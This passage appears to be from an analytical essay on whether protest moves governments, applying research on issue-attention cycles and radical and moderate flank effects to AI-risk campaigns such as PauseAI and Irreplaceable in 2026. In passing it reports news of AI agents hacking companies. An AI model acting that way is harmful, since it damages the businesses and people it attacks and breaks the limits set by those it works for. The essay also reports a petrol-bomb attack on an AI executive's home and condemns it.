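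Researchers can reduce this problem by controlling for news coverage, as Walgrave and Vliegenthart did, since the hospital story would show up there. However, marches reach politicians partly through news coverage, so controlling for it can hide part of a march's effect.

Political attention can also cause protest. In a 1999 study of women's issues in Congress, Soule and three colleagues found that protests followed hearings and did not lead to them. Olzak and Soule found that environmental protest increased after institutional activity. A hearing gives campaigners a date, a target and some reason to think that officials are listening.

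The sceptics build on these difficulties. Giugni (2008), in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, reports the sociologist Paul Burstein's argument that any direct effect of protest on policy shrinks or disappears once researchers account for what the public wants. If so, politicians are responding to voters, and marches are mostly a sign that voters are upset. Theda Skocpol, who compared 58 of the largest American membership organisations, is sceptical about movements other than labour. Jack Goldstone reanalysed William Gamson's sample of American protest groups from 1800 to 1945 and concluded that their success depended on whether a national crisis occurred, and that their tactics and organisation had no effect.

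Burstein's argument has a gap, because protest may help shape what the public wants. Giugni distinguishes an indirect model, in which a movement changes public opinion or wins over allies who then change policy, from a joint model, in which a movement succeeds only if opinion or allies are already favourable. A study that controls for opinion would miss the indirect effect. According to Johnson and colleagues, Burstein's own later review with April Linton found no evidence that controlling for public opinion reduced the estimated influence of movement organisations.

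The sceptics are more convincing about laws, where estimates of protest's direct effect range from none to modest, than about government attention. Shifts in public opinion do not easily explain the Belgian results on attention, because opinion rarely changes much from one week to the next. A sudden event like the hospital failure could still explain some of those results.

### How long attention lasts

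Even if protest wins attention, that attention may fade before anyone writes a law. In a 1972 essay on the environment, *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only experts and a few interest groups care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Next, they learn what a solution would require, including what they themselves would have to give up. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue replaces it. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the period of enthusiasm tend to survive.

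Downs thought this was most likely to happen to problems that do not directly harm most people, that come from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and that are not exciting enough to stay in the news. The risk of extinction from AI has the first two features, since nobody has experienced it and many people use AI products. But it may stay in the news, because AI companies keep producing dramatic stories. Electricity bills and layoffs are different, because the people affected get regular reminders.

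The cycle is a problem for Irreplaceable, whose timetable leaves more than two years between the walkout in autumn 2026 and a vote in Congress. If public alarm that autumn follows Downs's pattern, the drafting will take place after most voters have stopped paying attention, while the companies' lobbyists are still at work. A new accident could revive public interest at the right time, but campaigns can't control when accidents happen.

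A movement can also lose what it has won. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that governments make concessions to end disruption and withdraw them once it ends. Giugni notes that the many attempts to test this, mostly on American riots and welfare spending, produced no clear answer.

The environment fared better as a political issue than a simple reading of the cycle would suggest. Johnson and colleagues report that public support peaked around the first Earth Day in 1970 and dipped during the decade, but stayed above its mid-1960s level and rose again in the 1980s. Congress passed more than thirty major environmental laws in the 1970s, most of them after the peak. By then the movement had organisations that employed scientists, lawyers and lobbyists, and the Environmental Protection Agency had opened. In the 1980s Congress still gave the subject a fair amount of attention, while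 the Reagan administration cut the funding and powers of the agencies that enforced the laws.

A campaign can therefore start by raising alarm and work out its policy proposals later, as long as someone is still working on them when the alarm fades. It helps that Irreplaceable's partners include unions and consumer groups with permanent staff, but it is less certain that any of those staff will be working on catastrophic risk.

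### Where AI stands now

Polls about AI measure at least three things that are easy to confuse. One is how people feel about AI, and here it does badly. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an early 2026 NBC News poll in which AI had a worse balance of positive and negative views than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations.

Another is how much priority people give AI over other problems, which is still very low, at about 1 per cent in Gallup's poll. A politician who reads both polls has reason to criticise AI companies in speeches, but little reason to spend a year on an AI bill.

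The third is how much people worry about extinction. According to Transformer, a 2025 poll by Seismic placed it last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, while job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high. Yet most people in Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll were at least somewhat concerned about human survival. Worry may have grown over the year, especially after the news about AI agents hacking companies. But the two results are compatible even if it didn't, because Seismic compared people's worries and Quinnipiac measured this one on its own, and someone can be somewhat concerned about extinction but much more concerned about their job.

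A legislature could hold six hearings on data centres and electricity prices without discussing loss of control, and a study like the Belgian one would still count that attention to AI as a success for AI protesters. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer in spring 2026 that talk of extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest, and that the protests that matter would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. PauseAI's London march in November then drew several hundred, so McCoy was too pessimistic about turnout, at least in Britain.

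None of the protest studies described above covers AI, so applying their estimates to AI campaigns is an extrapolation. The timing of events in autumn 2026 gives little support for a large effect. News of the hacking came in September, the same month as Alex Sobel's bill in London and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill in Washington. The American walkout followed in October and PauseAI's march in November, too late to have caused either bill. Earlier, smaller protests may have helped, and so may ControlAI's lobbying, which had already produced the text of the British bill.

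A better test would need something that changes the size of a protest without changing how people feel about AI, perhaps rain. If a campaign rallied in 50 cities on the same day, a researcher could compare cities where rain kept people at home with similar cities that stayed dry, and see whether local news coverage, opinion or legislators' statements about AI differed afterwards. But only about two dozen people attended the San Francisco rally in October, and rallies that small might not make a measurable difference even in good weather.

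## How radical groups change support for moderate ones

A protest can change what people think of organisations that took no part in it. When the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London in November 2022, for example, some people may have revised their opinion of Friends of the Earth, which campaigns for similar policies. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. The radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or goals outsiders see as most extreme. The moderate flank is the part they see as most acceptable, and it works mainly through institutions. The effect is positive if the radicals increase the moderates' support or success, and negative if they reduce it.

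If radical groups increase support for moderate ones, a campaign without policy proposals could influence the content of policy indirectly. For example, marchers with "Freeze AI" placards might make voters and legislators more supportive of an organisation that has a finished bill on safety testing. The marchers would then have helped that bill without having an opinion on any of its clauses.

### Tactics, goals and mechanisms

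A group can be radical in its tactics, its goals, or both. One that holds authorised marches for a permanent worldwide halt to AI has moderate tactics and radical goals. One whose members glue themselves to a ministry's doors to demand an annual reporting form has radical tactics and moderate goals.

Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, defines radicalism by whether outside audiences see a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate. A group can therefore come to be seen as moderate without changing, if a more alarming group appears.

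Suppose one group smashes the windows of an AI laboratory in the same month that another collects signatures for compulsory safety testing. The petitioners look mild by comparison, and an observer who would have thought them pushy may now think them sensible. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. It can lead people to identify with the moderate group, which means feeling that its members are like them. Most people consider themselves reasonable, so they identify more easily with a group that seems reasonable, and they tend to support groups they identify with.

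Threats work differently because they can help petitioners without making anyone like them more. A minister worried about more broken windows may offer the petitioners a meeting or a law, hoping to isolate the people breaking them.

Guilt by association would hurt the petitioners, because an observer who doesn't distinguish between the two groups may conclude that people who want AI testing are vandals.

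### Money for the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" and tested the idea on the American civil rights movement by tracking the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970. This income included donations from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. The National Urban League was the most moderate of the seven and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) the most radical. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviews Haines's book on this research.

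The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, income generally fell at SNCC and at the Congress of Racial Equality, the next most radical group. Haines concluded that militancy had led white donors to support organisations that many people had once considered radical too, such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), and had not caused a white backlash against the moderates.

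The data are weak. Morgan points out that 46 per cent of the income figures are estimates or missing. The Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, whose militancy is central to the argument, are not among the seven organisations. The timing also fits the argument poorly, because the moderates' income began to rise three years before students founded SNCC. Donors may instead have been reacting to the same news as the militants, such as police attacks on peaceful marchers.

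Haines also argued that the radicals helped to produce laws, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Congress passed these during a racial crisis, and they met demands that the NAACP and the Urban League had been making for years. This is the threat mechanism, since officials who had to choose between moderate and radical demands chose the moderate ones. The Panthers can't have contributed, because the party formed only in 1966, but earlier unrest may have. If Haines is right, the militants made Congress act sooner, and the moderates had already settled much of what the laws would do.

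Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite scholars who thought that Black Power made nonviolent protest and integration more acceptable to the public. But when they compared mass nonviolent campaigns with and without an armed group fighting for the same cause, they found that the armed group had no significant effect on the campaign's success. They also warned that researchers' conclusions tend to reflect which cases they pick.

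Historical cases are also hard to interpret because a group may turn to radical tactics when a moderate rival is winning all the attention. A historian who sees radicals alongside successful moderates might then credit the radicals with the moderates' success, even though it came before the group turned radical.

### What the experiments found

Experimenters can avoid that problem by randomly choosing who reads about radicals. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two such experiments, conducted online with 2,772 participants.

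In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group whose goals and tactics varied between descriptions. The group wanted either better farm conditions and less meat-eating, or a complete end to the use of animals for food. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat lorries and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty, and rated their support for it.

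The second experiment, with 1,656 people, did the same for climate change. The first activist group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The second activist group lobbied, organised petitions and trained local people.

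| First group's tactics and goals | Support for the second animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the second climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate goals | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, radical goals | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate goals | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical goals | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Averaged over the two kinds of goal, one group's use of radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate one. Both increases equal about 0.14 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. This is below the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect. The effect was no weaker among Republicans than among Democrats.

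In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

Radical goals made no significant difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. But they hurt support for the group that held them even more than radical tactics did, lowering it from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats actions as better evidence than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good.

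The participants' other answers fit the contrast explanation. Those who had read about radical tactics saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. But the researchers only measured these responses and did not vary them experimentally, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it. The design also favoured contrast because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. With a longer gap, the bad impression of the radical group might have spread to the moderate one. There is a hint of this in the climate data, where the radicals' remaining effect on support was negative once the researchers accounted for how much participants thought other people supported the moderates.

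In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) tested the idea without knowing of those results, and also asked how the contrast affects the radicals. Participants read an invented newspaper article in which two groups were both peaceful, both violent, or one peaceful and one violent.

In the British study (485 people), a university was cutting back on sustainable food at its events. The peaceful group demonstrated and sent an email to staff and students. The violent group harassed people who showed no interest in its petition, and its demonstration injured a security guard. Support for the peaceful group was 4.12 out of 7 when the other group was violent and 3.36 when both were peaceful. This effect, 0.50 standard deviations, is more than three times as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found. Support for the violent group was slightly lower when the other group was peaceful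 than when both were violent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The American study (455 people) covered fracking in a Utah county, and the result was roughly the reverse. The violent group rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed equipment. It lost 0.54 standard deviations of support when readers could compare it with a peaceful group. The peaceful group gained 0.16, which was not statistically significant. Only people who already sympathised with environmentalism supported the peaceful group significantly more.

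The two results are closer than they look. An effect of 0.16 is about the size that Simpson and colleagues found in much larger experiments, and the American study had too few participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. Dasch and colleagues suggest the articles' wording as another possible reason for the difference. The American article told readers that the two groups had once been a single movement and had split over tactics, while the British one mentioned no shared past. If they are right, moderates gain less when the public knows that the two groups have a common origin.

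In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), two of whom also worked on Simpson's experiments, tested how extreme protest affects support for the movement behind it. They ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology website Psyciencia. People gave less support to movements that blocked highways or vandalised property, whether the cause was animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump or opposition to abortion. The researchers examined this reaction further in three of the experiments and found that observers thought the actions immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, and so identified with it less. These findings are compatible with a positive radical flank effect, because a group can damage its own reputation while improving a more moderate group's.

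In the largest experiment, extreme protest did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens and compared the effects of a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group that carried it out, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the four protests and a control group, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect as small as Simpson's.

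The French finding on policy support seems to conflict with two studies reported in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants disliked activists who used extreme tactics, but the psychologist Nylund and colleagues found no evidence that participants' support for climate action fell. Samples of that size can easily miss a small drop, so the French result deserves more weight. But Simpson and colleagues also found no harm to the wider cause, and their result is harder to dismiss because their climate experiment had 1,656 participants. Perhaps people in France react differently to radical tactics.

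Moderates may be able to gain public support by actively distancing themselves from radicals, as moderate climate activists did in *They’re going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults.

A positive radical flank effect on public opinion is therefore possible, but it is small and doesn't appear in every experiment. Where it did appear, it came from tactics that most campaigners would refuse to use.

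### Just Stop Oil on the motorway

Participants in an experiment have to read about the radicals, but elsewhere radicals must first get noticed. Just Stop Oil was very good at that. From 7 to 11 November 2022, its members blocked the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above the traffic, often with only one or two people on each.

Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, knew the dates of Just Stop Oil's protests in advance and commissioned a nationally representative YouGov survey. YouGov questioned 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. The share who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth and to support it more. The study later appeared in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests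 Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). Brent Simpson, who led the 2022 experiments, co-wrote it, so the study and those experiments are not entirely independent.

The effect is even smaller than the headline figure. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for a rise in support of about 0.02 points. Average support rose by 0.06 points, so even if the whole association is causal, awareness of Just Stop Oil explains only about a third of the rise. People did not become more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth.

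A before-and-after survey also can't rule out other causes for the change. Everyone in Britain could hear about the blockade, so there was no unexposed group to compare with. The United Nations climate conference COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November and was in the news throughout. Support for climate policies rose over the same two weeks, and Social Change Lab attributes most of that increase to the conference.

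Social Change Lab argues that the conference can't explain the Friends of the Earth result. If it did, people who had heard more about Just Stop Oil should also have become keener on climate policies, but if anything they became slightly less keen, though this could be chance. The argument is reasonable, but someone who read a lot of environmental news that fortnight would have come across both groups, and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth because of its own work. Comparing each person's answers in the two interviews removes the influence of fixed traits such as age, but not of what they read in between.

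The survey may have produced some of the contrast itself, because it described both groups and asked about them one after the other. People are also unreliable about which groups they have heard of. Ninety-two per cent claimed to know of Just Stop Oil, but around 60 per cent also claimed to know of an organisation that Social Change Lab had made up.

### From opinion to rules

There is much less evidence that radical groups change rules than that they change opinions, and people can feel slightly warmer toward a moderate group like Friends of the Earth without any law changing.

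Bill McKibben, an American writer who co-founded the climate group 350.org, called on universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. In a 2019 study of the American climate debate, Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman found that this campaign drew attention to milder ideas that had been marginal, such as a carbon tax, even though divestment made limited progress. Dasch and colleagues count the study as evidence of a positive radical flank effect on how the media frame the issue. The study is relevant to AI because McKibben's demand was more radical than the campaign's methods. However, it measured only public debate, and Congress has never passed a carbon tax.

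The case of Insulate Britain comes closer to showing a change in rules. The group blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the tactic was unpopular, but that Social Change Lab credits it with massively raising the profile of home insulation. Insulate Britain said its direct action had failed. More moderate groups working on insulation then gained ground, which led to policy changes, according to Transformer. This sequence fits a positive radical flank effect, but Transformer does not specify the policies or show that ministers acted because of the roadblocks. Energy bills also rose steeply in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, which gave any British government a strong reason to spend on insulation.

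Just Stop Oil had a narrower demand, that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. In March 2025, it announced that it would end its disruptive protests because it had won. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that the group had made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue and forced politicians to take a public position on them. This is evidence that the group set the agenda, but crediting it with the policy as well would require evidence that the Labour Party, which promised before the 2024 election to issue no new licences, would otherwise have kept issuing them.

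Berglund and colleagues also show how little control Just Stop Oil had over its message. Factiva, a news database that sorts articles by subject largely automatically, classified articles about the group most often as civil unrest, followed by crime. It classified almost as many under tennis as under climate change, because activists had disrupted Wimbledon. The protests did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's climate targets, but their effects on support for the climate movement and on government repression of protest were harder to determine.

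Some of the evidence on elections is worse for radicals. Dasch and colleagues review several studies, of which one by Omar Wasow found that violent protests against racism led more white Americans to vote Republican, and another found that the Green Party received fewer votes in places near environmental sabotage. Legislators are elected, so these losses could affect regulation more than a small rise in sympathy for a moderate group. A study by Elizabeth Tompkins links radical flanks to political progress but also to more repression of both radicals and moderates.

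### Radical goals and lawful tactics

Most AI risk groups demand much more than Just Stop Oil, up to a worldwide halt, but break the law much less. PauseAI does not allow its members to do anything illegal, according to Transformer. Stop AI, which has blocked OpenAI's doors, is an exception.

The best-supported mechanism may therefore not apply to PauseAI. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, the group most like PauseAI had moderate tactics and radical goals. Support for a moderate group was slightly higher alongside this group than alongside one with moderate tactics and goals, by 0.22 points out of 7 in one experiment and 1.8 out of 100 in the other. Both differences could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, demanding a permanent halt loses a group support and does little for an organisation that wants safety testing.

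The experiments may underestimate the effect of radical goals, because each participant read about them once, for a few minutes, and familiarity could take years to build. A legislator who hears about an AI treaty every month may come to see compulsory testing as the cautious option. The carbon tax seems to have benefited in this way from the demand for divestment. So far, the evidence for this slower effect concerns public discussion rather than legislation.

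It is also unclear whether the public sees a pause as radical. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that a pause was broadly popular with Americans. If so, moderate groups have little to gain from seeming less radical by comparison, at least among voters. AI companies and legislators may see a pause very differently.

Contrast also works only if the public can tell the moderates from the radicals. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements, where that distinction is clear. British adults knew of Friends of the Earth long before the gantry protests. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that outside Silicon Valley and Washington, the usual reaction to AI safety advocates is "Who are you guys?" Moderates whom hardly anyone has heard of have little public support to gain from the contrast.

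People who know the field often see a single group. Transformer describes AI safety as deeply entangled with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and funded much of the early research. The two share donors and conference speakers, and the public finds them hard to separate. Similarly, in the study where moderates gained no significant support, the fracking article told readers that the groups had a common origin.

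Simpson and colleagues point out that opponents can also encourage people to confuse radical groups with moderate ones. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports AI development, has reported raising more than $75 million. It could spend some of that on advertisements linking the sponsor of a modest testing bill to the angriest protesters. The commentator Anton Leicht, who has broader objections to an AI safety movement, warns that protests risk linking reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

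Some organisations already distance themselves from radical rhetoric. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him as director of public engagement, when clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper response to the AI race was to burn down the labs. The organisation said such statements did not reflect its values, and Sherman said he regretted the wording. The Austrian experiment suggests that publicly separating from radicals helps moderates, provided the public notices.

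Radical groups might still help moderates by making officials and companies feel threatened, since this depends on how those targets react rather than on how voters feel. None of the experiments tested it. A minister has little reason to fear an authorised march of a few hundred people, but might worry about the votes of the much larger number who tell pollsters that AI frightens them. That pressure would come from public opinion and could help moderates without any property damage, though it might not give them a role in drafting regulation.

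### The hunger strikes and the attack on Altman's home

In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. Michael Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week because he thought a short PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore. The strikers addressed their demands to the AI companies and did not ask governments for a law.

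The effect of a hunger strike is hard to predict from the experiments. Feinberg and colleagues define extreme protest as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, and sitting outside an office without eating is neither. That may have spared the strikers the public's anger, but it would also have given moderates little to contrast with. Transformer's account mentions attention in the press and online but includes no measurement of public opinion.

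Late that year OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that a Stop AI activist had allegedly made. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

In the early hours of April 10, 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters and reportedly found a list of other AI executives' home addresses in his backpack. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

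The attack met the conditions for guilt by association because it was violent, the suspect shared the campaigners' fears, and opponents could use the forum messages to link the suspect to a named organisation. The radicals in the experiments belonged to groups whose names readers could distinguish from the moderates', but a lone attacker has no group name, so the public may associate the attack with whichever group it has heard of.

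People in the AI field quickly condemned the attack, but some social media users celebrated it, including many on Instagram under their full names. Transformer's evidence of public reaction consists of posts like these, and people who joke under a news story are not a representative sample of the public. In Quinnipiac University's poll five months later, a large majority of Americans supported independent safety standards. The attack clearly had not destroyed support for regulation, but a single poll cannot show whether support would have been higher without it.

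## How moderate groups change what radical ones achieve

PauseAI's demand for a treaty may do better or worse because other organisations are asking the same officials for less. Researchers call this a moderate flank effect, though they use the term much less often and less consistently than "radical flank effect". It can refer to how the public sees a radical group when people can compare it with a moderate one, as in the American fracking experiment, where the violent group lost support. For questions about law, it is more useful to define the effect as the change moderate groups cause in what radical ones achieve. The effect is positive if the radicals get more of what they want and negative if they get less.

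### Someone to bargain with

A minister who wants protest marches to stop needs to negotiate with someone who can say what would satisfy the marchers, trade one clause for another, and tell the public afterwards that the result is acceptable. A campaign that refuses to discuss details can't do this, but a moderate organisation can, and it may get a stronger law from a worried minister than either group could have won alone.

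A moderate group may also reduce the pressure on a minister to do more. If a respected organisation welcomes a weak law, many voters will assume that the government has dealt with the problem. Casual supporters then stop protesting, and those who continue look unreasonable.

Suppose we could score the strictness of an AI law from 0 to 10. Left alone, a government would pass a law that scores 1, but it would go as high as 6 to end the protests. The protesters want 10 and won't negotiate. A moderate group that is happy with 3 will probably get about 3. That is better for the protesters than 1, but worse than the 6 that a more stubborn negotiator might have won. The moderate group's effect depends on the least it will accept and on what the government would have done without anyone to bargain with.

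David Baron, Margaret Neale and Hayagreeva Rao modelled this kind of "good cop, bad cop" bargaining in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016), for campaigns aimed at companies. A radical group is willing to confront a company and damage its business, while a moderate group prefers to cooperate. The company weighs what it would lose by changing its practices against what it would lose in a confrontation. Their main result is that the radical threat strengthens the moderates, because the company will concede more to a cooperative group if that helps it avoid a hostile one.

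For example, a company might expect a boycott to cost it $10 million. It puts the chance of a boycott at 50 per cent, or 10 per cent if it first reaches an agreement with a respected environmental group. The agreement then saves it $4 million on average, so it would spend up to that much on the changes the group wants. If the activists would boycott it anyway, the agreement gives it no protection. Moderate AI groups have this weakness, because no policy institute can promise a minister that PauseAI will stop protesting.

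### What happened to 53 protest groups

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) covers a sample of 53 groups that challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Gamson tried to count how many gained acceptance as legitimate participants in politics, how many won new advantages for the people they spoke for, and how many did both. According to Meyer, the study followed groups for 15 years after the peak of their challenge.

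| Outcome | Acceptance | New advantages | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | 20 (38%) |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | 5 (9%) |
| Gains without recognition | No | Yes | 6 (11%) |
| Collapse | No | No | 22 (42%) |

Co-optation, in which a movement gets recognition or a seat but not the changes it asked for, was the rarest outcome. Of the 25 groups that gained acceptance, 20 also won advantages, compared with 6 of the 28 that weren't accepted. This is mildly reassuring for a group deciding whether to accept a seat on a government committee. But it doesn't show that acceptance produced the advantages, because a group strong enough to gain acceptance could often win advantages too.

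The figures also can't show a moderate flank effect, because Gamson scored each group separately. If a government recognised a moderate trade union and passed a modest law for it to isolate a revolutionary one, the moderate union would count as a full response and the revolutionary one as a collapse, but the table wouldn't show that the two outcomes were connected.

Gamson found that groups with a single issue did better than groups with several, and that groups that wanted to remove their opponents from power rarely won anything. "Freeze AI" is a single issue even though it doesn't specify the rule, while Irreplaceable's "say", "stake" and "slowdown" cover several. A ban on superintelligence would leave the heads of AI companies in their jobs, but a company whose main purpose is to build superintelligence might fight the ban as hard as an attempt to remove them. Part of the advantage of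 narrow demands may come from groups choosing modest demands because they already have a good chance of winning.

Amenta and colleagues explain why later researchers have mostly dropped or modified Gamson's measures. A group with very ambitious goals may fail by its own standards and still win a lot for the people it represents. A group can also provoke repression, which is worse than failing, and Gamson's four outcomes don't cover that. Some advantages are tiny, such as a one-off symbolic benefit meant to reassure voters.

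Acceptance has also become less informative, because democracies now generally recognise the groups that challenge them. Amenta and colleagues think it is more useful to ask whether people from a movement gain government posts, which in the United States happens far more often by appointment than by election. By that standard, a campaigner getting a job running the agency that tests AI models would be much stronger evidence of influence than a campaigner meeting a minister.

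It is even unclear how much a group must win to count as successful. Meyer describes Gamson's test as winning some portion of what the group claims, while Amenta and colleagues describe it as mainly achieving the group's goals. If PauseAI's campaigning led to mandatory safety testing but no pause, PauseAI would pass Meyer's version of the test and fail the other.

### How governments absorb protest

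A government can weaken a movement without making a deal with anyone. Meyer describes how governments adopt a movement's language, recognise some of its organisations and give its members jobs. People brought in this way then tend to ask for less. The United States created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, partly in response to the peace movement, and its appointees learned to talk only about arms control. Similarly, opponents of pollution learned to negotiate over how much pollution was acceptable.

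Meyer also draws on Nancy Matthews's research on the American feminist campaign against rape. Activists had presented rape as the worst part of a wider system of male power. The government turned it into a matter of public safety and employed activists to provide services. The campaign changed the law and established rape crisis centres. But activists then found it harder to mobilise people, and the wider critique of society got less attention.

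Reforms can also split a coalition whose members joined for different reasons. When the United States ended conscription in 1972, the movement against the Vietnam War lost some of its most committed recruits, young men who had feared for their own lives. American involvement in the war ended, but the radical student groups' broader demands for a more democratic society mostly disappeared from politics. Meyer concludes that a government can make further protest much harder without satisfying even the largest part of a coalition. Irreplaceable's coalition looks easy to split this way. A law that protected households from the cost of powering data centres might satisfy some of its partners without addressing catastrophic risk.

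Meyer argues that activists need to recognise when such an offer is a good deal and negotiate it, because a movement can hold the public's attention only for a limited time. Absorption can also give a movement lasting influence. American crime victims who organised for themselves, for example, changed criminal justice policy and won a place in later negotiations over it.

This weakens the complaint that moderates settle for too little. Critics tend to compare a weak law with the strongest one the government might have passed at the height of the protests. If public alarm was about to fade, the realistic alternative may have been no law.

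### Who the moderates are in AI

Policy institutes are obvious candidates for the moderate role because they publish detailed proposals and advise officials, who already treat them as legitimate participants. But they usually have no mass membership, so a minister can easily ignore them when nobody is protesting.

Advocacy non-profits that sponsor bills are closer to the campaigners. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, for example, co-sponsored an AI safety bill in California in 2024. Many people in these organisations share PauseAI's fear of extinction, so they have less reason than most negotiators to accept a symbolic rule. ControlAI is harder to place because it uses conventional methods to pursue an unconventional bill.

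Radicals and moderates also sign the same documents. PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, and so did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies. A government could bargain with any one of them. A union might reasonably settle for protection of its members' jobs, and signing alongside PauseAI would not oblige it to hold out for more.

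### When the companies take the moderate position

In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began asking for a slower pace themselves. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals Altman and Musk*. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed its general direction within nine hours.

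In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators, with the kind of access its employees have, check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law hinders agreement. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting model training.

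In November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the pace of development, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

These companies are moderates only in the sense that officials can bargain with them instead of with the radicals. They have routine access to power, so they are not part of a social movement, and they would have to obey any rule they negotiated. In Baron, Neale and Rao's model, the company is the target of the campaign, whereas here the targets have chosen to act as the moderates. Unlike a non-profit, which gives up something it wanted when it settles for a weak rule, a company may save money by settling.

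The companies' warnings probably helped the campaigners, because a fear is harder to dismiss when the companies building AI share it. Irreplaceable quoted Amodei and Altman on the page advertising its October walkout. But the warnings also gave legislators a milder way to support slowing down. Berkowitz described Bernie Sanders's pause as the more extreme alternative, and suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

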